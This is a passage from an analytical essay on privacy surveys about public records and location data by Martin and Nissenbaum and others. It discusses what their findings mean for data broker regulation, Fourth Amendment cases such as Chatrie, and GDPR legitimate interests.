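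Majority support for full online access is consistent with the negative ratings of data brokers. People can want property sales posted online so that buyers can compare prices, and still object when an employer looks up an applicant's house. Low ratings for particular uses are therefore not evidence that people want the records closed.

The two surveys agree in other respects. Munson and colleagues' respondents were more comfortable with searches by city or postcode than with searches by name. They minded searches by home address less for property sales, where the address is central to the record, than for donations. They were also more comfortable with searches by people in their own city or state than with searches by foreigners abroad.

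Munson and colleagues also asked whether open records might discourage people from donating or buying property, which the vignettes don't cover. Among respondents who wanted donation records restricted or closed, 33% said they were likely to give less in future, against 3% of the rest. Surprise at learning of the websites from the questionnaire doesn't explain this, since the figures were 27% and 2% among those who already knew of them. There was no such effect on plans to buy property. These are stated intentions, and the study did not check what anyone later gave.

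The sample was small and unusual. Only 14% of the households that received the questionnaire replied, probably those with the strongest views. Half of the respondents were Democrats and 97% had voted. Munson and colleagues found no differences by age, but only five respondents were under 35, so the survey could hardly have detected the age pattern that Martin and Nissenbaum later reported.

### Advice on releasing records

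Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that agencies should stop treating access to records as all or nothing. Agencies could check the identity or role of people who ask for records, give different users different levels of access, and require users to commit to using the records only for stated purposes. They could also use contracts to bind the companies that handle the data. A county might, for example, show everyone what a house sold for, require a login to search by an owner's name, and supply the complete file only to firms that agree not to resell it.

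The survey supports the premise of this advice, that people distinguish between recipients and between sources. But no vignette mentioned a login, a stated purpose or a contract, so we don't know how many of the lost points any of these remedies would restore.

A more serious gap is the choice of recipients. The bank, employer, car dealer and party guest all want to know something about an individual for their own ends. Martin and Nissenbaum did not ask about a journalist checking whether a mayor bought land before a rezoning, a political party contacting registered voters, or a watchdog comparing sentences across courts. Such uses are a large part of the case for open records. When Munson and colleagues asked why donation records are public, about half of the respondents said this keeps politics transparent. The people whom journalists investigate may object to the scrutiny, but the second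 step of contextual integrity could still favour it because it serves the purposes of democratic politics. A rule based on the ratings alone could therefore restrict uses that the ratings don't cover.

Martin and Nissenbaum are modest about how much policy their work can settle. In the digest they present access to records about identifiable people as "one immediate application", and in the location article they write that those findings "alone do not support specific lines of legal regulation". The same applies to the public records study. An agency can learn from it that "anything goes" is not what people expect, but not which restriction to adopt.

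Staged access also has practical problems. Munson and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to see a record can copy it and post it elsewhere. Identity checks could deter people with good reasons for staying anonymous, such as a tenant looking into a landlord who sits on the city council. But limiting access by purpose is workable for at least some records. Since the 1990s, the federal Driver's Privacy Protection Act has restricted the release of personal details from state motor vehicle records to a list of permitted uses, unless the driver consents.

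### Data brokers and the law in 2026

American law has begun to restrict data brokers, but it largely doesn't restrict their use of public records. Diamantis notes that US privacy law is growing, mostly at the state level. California has gone furthest on deletion. On 1 January 2026, its privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, opened a website where residents can tell all registered brokers at once to delete their personal information and stop selling it. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) describes the platform as the first of its kind and reports more than 600 active brokers and over 325,000 people signed up by July.

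Brokers have had to act on the requests since 1 August. According to CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests*, they must collect new requests at least every 45 days. They must also keep lists of people who have asked for deletion, so that they do not gather and sell the same information again. A broker that ignores a request risks a penalty of $200 per request per day, as Mondaq's *Is Your Business a Data Broker?* explains.

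CalPrivacy counts a company as a data broker only if people did not give it the information directly, which is close to what the survey respondents disliked. Each person must still object through the platform, and fewer than one in a hundred Californians had done so by July. But a single request is far less work than writing to 600 companies, so the platform offers a more realistic choice than most privacy notices do.

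The law exempts the records that Martin and Nissenbaum studied. Brokers do not have to delete information that the government makes public, according to JD Supra's *California's Deletion Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP) is Live*. A broker that has copied the value of someone's house from a county website can keep it after that person asks for deletion. The exemption depends on where the information first came from, but the respondents also cared about who passed it on.

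Free speech law gives legislators a reason to be cautious about restricting the use of public records. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish a broadcaster for accurately reporting a name from court records open to the public. The Court added that states wishing to protect privacy in such proceedings should keep the information out of public documents. The case concerned the press, and courts might treat the bulk sale of personal files differently. Still, it suggests that it is legally safer for an agency to limit what it releases, as Martin and Nissenbaum advise, than for a legislature to try to stop brokers from passing on what an agency has already published.

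## Location data gathered in public places

Under the plain view doctrine, someone who walks into a clinic in view of the street cannot complain of being seen. Phones and cameras now record such movements for people who were not there. Martin and Nissenbaum left location out of their first two studies because they thought it needed separate attention. In their third study, they asked when people find it acceptable to capture and use data about movements in places long regarded as public, although their list of places also included home and work.

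### The pilot

The vignettes varied who collected the location data, how precise it was, how often they collected it and how long they kept it. In one, the FBI continuously collects a person's nearest street address and stores it for an hour. A pilot with 1,200 Mechanical Turk workers helped settle the wording.

Respondents did not distinguish between "GPS coordinates" and "location". Replacing "location" with the nearest street address raised the rating by only 5.69 points on the 200-point scale, and replacing it with the city raised it by 8.19. The frequency of collection had no significant effect, but each step up in storage time lowered the rating by 8.80 points.

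Vignettes about "you" averaged a rating of −35, and vignettes about "a person" averaged −27. The main study used the third person, so its ratings are probably milder than people would give if they pictured themselves being tracked. The average rating was about −36 whether general questions about trust and privacy came before or after the vignettes, which eases the worry about question order in the mobile app surveys.

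### Three versions of the main survey

For the main study, Martin and Nissenbaum used KnowledgeNetworks, an online panel that recruits American households at random and gives them internet access if they lack it. Each respondent rated 30 vignettes from one of three versions.

In the place version, a recipient gets location data from a device or service and uses it to work out whether a person was at a certain place. For example, an employer uses licence-plate readers to find out whether someone was at a liquor store. The duration version adds how long the tracking lasted, from a few minutes to a year. The inference version also adds a conclusion about the person that depends on the place. The recipient infers from a liquor store visit whether the person has a drinking problem, from a restaurant visit who their friends are, and from a shoe store visit how susceptible they are to shoe advertisements.

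| | Place | Place and duration | Place, duration and inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 480 | 483 | 435 |
| Average rating, all vignettes | −28.66 | −35.96 | −46.16 |
| Average rating, FBI | −0.04 | −11.20 | −35.67 |
| Average rating, commercial service such as Yelp | −47.14 | −46.09 | −46.80 |
| City emergency service, compared with commercial service | +42.39 | +16.74 | +4.42 |
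| Family member, compared with commercial service | +33.70 | +23.04 | +19.08 |
| Employer, compared with commercial service | −3.00 | −7.52 | −1.28 |
| Data broker, compared with commercial service | +0.77 | +0.03 | −0.88 |
| Each step up in duration | not included | −1.64 | −0.49 |

The results from the place version alone count against the dichotomy between public and private. A visit to a shoe store is equally public whoever learns of it, yet respondents rated the FBI about 47 points above a commercial service as a recipient. Martin and Nissenbaum write that respondents found data brokers the most repugnant recipients, but in the regression brokers scored level with commercial services and slightly above employers. Respondents seem to object to tracking by businesses in general, including brokers.

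### Inference or added detail

As the vignettes became more detailed, the average rating fell by 17.5 points. The effect of duration also shrank. Extending the tracking from a few minutes to a year lowered the rating by about 6.6 points in the duration version and about 2 in the inference version. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people who worry about long tracking are really worried about what it reveals.

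Two results count against the simpler explanation that any added detail makes tracking sound worse. Commercial services scored about −47 in all three versions, even though that was far enough from the bottom of the scale for ratings to fall. Martin and Nissenbaum also report that vignettes with "a few minutes" of tracking scored the same as vignettes that gave no duration, although the slope in their regression table implies a gap of about four points.

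Other results fit their reading badly. Stating an inference cut the effect of duration by 70%, but it also cut the FBI's lead over commercial services by 70% and the emergency service's lead by 74%. Since most other details lost influence too, duration's decline is little evidence that inferences had been the real concern. The content of the inference also mattered little. Finding out whether someone has a chronic illness scored within a point of finding out how susceptible they are to shoe advertisements. Those scores are averages over all recipients, so approval of an ambulance service learning about an illness may have offset disapproval of an employer learning about it. But people who judged tracking by what it reveals should still have rated the two inferences differently.

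The National Mall in Washington is Martin and Nissenbaum's strongest evidence. When the vignettes included no inference about the person, respondents rated tracking someone on the Mall about the same as tracking them at a restaurant. When both vignettes included an inference, which for the Mall was whether the person attends protests, the Mall's rating was 6 points lower than the restaurant's. The amount of detail can't explain this difference, since both vignettes had gained an inference.

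I think purpose explains the overall pattern better than either account. The vignettes present the inference as something the recipient is trying to find out. A respondent who reads that the FBI is checking whether a person was at a shoe store can imagine a suspect and a crime. That charitable explanation no longer fits if the FBI also wants to know about the person's weakness for shoe advertisements. Respondents had no such explanation for Yelp's interest to begin with.

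The pilot supports this: the FBI scored 16 points below companies offering local reviews or recommendations, whereas it scored above them in the main study. Continuously collecting and storing location data suggests mass surveillance when the FBI does it, but a company that recommends nearby restaurants has an obvious use for a customer's location. None of the versions gave a reassuring aim, such as finding out whether the person is safe. Researchers could add one to some vignettes to separate purpose from inference.

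### Naming a place

In a follow-up, about 300 Turk workers rated 20 vignettes each. Half saw vignettes that named only a recipient and a source, such as "The FBI acquires location data from the signal of a mobile phone". The other half saw vignettes that also named a place, worded as in the main study. Naming a place lowered the average rating for the FBI from +30 to roughly +10 and for the emergency service from +38 to +14. The average fell from +25 to −7 for data from mapping apps and from +8 to −4 for data from phone signals.

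The longer vignette names a place, but it also describes somebody checking up on "a person", whereas the short one mentions no individual. Some of the drop may therefore be a reaction to singling someone out. Comparing "at these coordinates" with "at a liquor store" would have isolated the effect of the place.

Even so, the result shows that a question about "location data" gives respondents little information. Martin and Nissenbaum apply the point to phone settings. Investigators had found that AccuWeather's app kept recording and selling users' locations after they had refused tracking. Martin and Nissenbaum imagine a charitable explanation, in which the company stopped using GPS coordinates and worked out positions from nearby Wi-Fi routers instead. A card payment at a drugstore would also reveal that the user had been there, without any coordinates. Someone who refuses location tracking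 presumably means to refuse all of these methods, so a setting that blocks only GPS doesn't do what they asked.

### Why the source mattered so little

In the public records study, changing the source moved ratings by up to 65 points. In the location study, the largest difference from the baseline source, social media posts, was about 10 points, for fitness apps in the duration version. However, "source" means different things in the two studies. In the public records study, it is whoever supplies the information, which can be the person concerned. In the location study, it is the device or service that captures the data: a phone signal, a licence-plate reader, a camera with facial recognition, a fitness app, a mapping app or a social media post.

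No location vignette describes someone asking the person for the information, so the vignettes lack the contrast that produced most of the effect for public records. Brokers appear as recipients instead. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that people care more about who is involved than about the equipment. The vignettes also don't specify who operates the device or hands over the data, so a respondent can't tell whether the FBI got a phone's location with a warrant, bought it from a broker or picked up the signal itself.

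Martin and Nissenbaum advise regulators against writing rules for particular technologies, since a company barred from using one could switch to another that people dislike just as much. Survey responses differed little between devices, which supports this advice, at least for the six devices in the study.

### Turk workers and the national panel

The first two studies relied on Mechanical Turk, whose workers are not a random sample of Americans. To see whether this mattered, Martin and Nissenbaum also gave each of the three versions of the main survey to about 400 Turk workers. The averages fell in the same order as on the panel, from −23 to −27 to −51, but the total drop was 28 points, compared with 17.5 on the panel. About three-quarters of the panel were over 35, compared with fewer than half of the Turk workers.

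Martin and Nissenbaum judge the Turk sample to be of higher quality than the panel, but find that both lead to the same theoretical conclusions. They counted respondents as unresponsive if they left the slider at zero for more than 20 of the 30 vignettes or pushed it to one end for more than 25. They excluded 10%, 13% and 16% of the panel in the three versions under this rule, compared with 2%, 5% and 11% on Turk.

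One good reason the comparison favors Turk is that its workers hardly ever left the slider untouched. The other half of the rule, which discards people who kept to the ends of the slider, is doubtful because it excludes anyone who sincerely thinks every scenario is "Definitely Not OK". The share of people who kept to the ends rose with each added detail, from about 4% to 12% on the panel and from 2% to 11% on Turk, which suggests that some of them were objecting rather than being careless. If so, discarding them made the panel look more tolerant than it was. The comparison gives some reassurance that the earlier studies got the direction of effects right, but much less that they measured how acceptable Americans in general find a practice.

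### A 2025 survey of data from location brokers

Awasthi, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *From "I have nothing to hide" to "It looks like stalking"*, surveyed 1,405 Americans about the kinds of location data that brokers sell. Their vignettes describe who wants the data, for what purpose and in what form. In one example, a doctor wants a patient's detailed walking activity to monitor the patient's wellness. Removing implausible combinations left 445 vignettes, each with a map or similar picture of the data. Respondents rated their comfort on a five-point scale.

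Respondents were particularly uncomfortable with data about movement, such as the routes a person often travels. Martin and Nissenbaum had asked only about presence at a place, so this finding extends their results to data that brokers can readily supply. Routes also reveal habits that a single visit does not, so the discomfort is at least consistent with a concern about what others could infer from the data.

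The two studies' results on precision seem to conflict. In the pilot, blurring a location to the level of a city gained only 8 points. Awasthi and colleagues found a distinct preference for blurred data, especially for routes, where the blurred version gives only the census tracts in which a trip began and ended. The pictures may explain the difference, because a map shows what has been left out, while a respondent who reads "city" instead of "location" has to imagine it. Comfort is also closer to personal preference than the "OK" of the earlier surveys, so a rise in comfort doesn't prove that people consider the sale of blurred data legitimate.

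### Location in the Supreme Court

American courts have moved away from the view that people give up their privacy by going out in public or carrying a phone. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled against police who had attached a GPS device to a car and tracked it for 28 days. The majority relied on the trespass to the car, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately that the third-party doctrine is poorly suited to the digital age. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court recognised a reasonable expectation of privacy in location records held by a phone company, in a case involving 127 days of data.

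On 29 June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to provide information about phones near the scene at the time. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining a user's location history from Google is a search, "even though for only a limited time" (quoted in UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*). Justice Kagan wrote that people do not surrender their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Court did not decide whether this warrant made the search reasonable.

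The ruling fits the finding that the length of tracking matters little, but it fits less well with how respondents ranked the recipients. The Constitution restrains the police and mostly does not restrict companies, yet respondents were far more tolerant of the FBI than of Yelp. The vignettes closest to *Chatrie* are those in which the FBI uses phone data to learn whether a person was at a certain place, and in the place version the FBI's average was almost zero. A prosecutor could cite that figure and a defence lawyer could cite the −36 from the inference version, but neither would settle the case, because no vignette mentions a crime, a warrant or the bystanders whose phones a geofence also picks up.

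### Legitimate interests under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the individual's interests, rights and freedoms do not override it. Under guidance from the British regulator, which Martin and Nissenbaum cite, the individual's interests may override the company's when it uses data "in ways the individual does not reasonably expect". Since respondents rejected most commercial uses of location data, Martin and Nissenbaum argue that fewer uses qualify than companies claim.

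The argument needs an extra step, because respondents rated whether practices were OK, not whether they expected them. A phone user may expect a restaurant app to track her and still think it should not. Her rating is relevant to the legal test only if "reasonably expect" means "are entitled to expect" rather than "predict", and even then it is only one consideration in the balance. The respondents were also American, and the Dutch answers in the survey by Vitak and colleagues show that norms differ between countries.

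### Should judges consult surveys?

American law has the same ambiguity. In an abstract reprinted in the American Judges Association's *So What Exactly Is A Reasonable Expectation Of Privacy?* (2019), the law professor Matthew Tokson observes that the Supreme Court had decided more than forty cases under this standard without explaining what makes an expectation reasonable. In *Jones*, Justice Alito wrote of the average person's expectations. On that view, the question is partly factual, and a judge who answers it alone is guessing what millions of other people expect. The law professors Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz argue that polling keeps judges from giving too much weight to their own beliefs and those of their social circle. Martin and Nissenbaum adopt this argument.

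But popular expectations can be mistaken. People often don't know how tracking works, and the location study suggests that when a description leaves out details, they assume the details are harmless. The practice being judged can also shape expectations. If enough companies track everyone for long enough, people will come to expect it, and a court that defers to their expectations will approve the tracking.

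Diamantis develops this second objection against contextual integrity as a legal standard. If a company abruptly changes how it uses data, people protest, and a court can compare the change with existing norms and forbid it. If the company moves in small steps, people get used to each one, and by the time anybody sues, the norm has changed to match the practice. Judicial errors add to the drift. A company can slightly alter a practice that a judge wrongly forbids and try again, but if a judge wrongly allows a practice, people adapt to it, and the theory gives later courts no fixed baseline to return to. Nissenbaum conceded in *Privacy in Context* that the framework appears to provide "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice".

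Surveys could slow this process, because a dated survey is a record of what the norm used to be. But a judge would need a reason from outside the polls to prefer an old one to a new one. Surveys also invite another problem that Diamantis raises, which is that complicated standards favour whichever side can pay for better lawyers and experts. Going by the location study, a company defending its mapping app could commission a survey about "location data" that mentions no place, and report a rating like the +25 in the follow-up. The plaintiff could get a rating like −7 with a survey that names the place, but only if she could afford to commission one.

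Martin and Nissenbaum reply, in part, that they never proposed to settle the question by polling. In their public records article, they call popular opinion "but one determinant" of legitimate expectations, a passage Diamantis quotes. The theory's moral step is meant to identify norms that have become bad. Diamantis answers that this step gives a judge a long list of values, including freedom, efficiency, security and democracy, without ranking them, so a judge could defend almost any result.

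Commercial services scored about −47 after more than a decade of smartphone apps that track location, so people had not come to accept this tracking through long exposure. A single survey can't show whether the rating used to be even lower. That would require putting the same vignettes to a new sample every few years.
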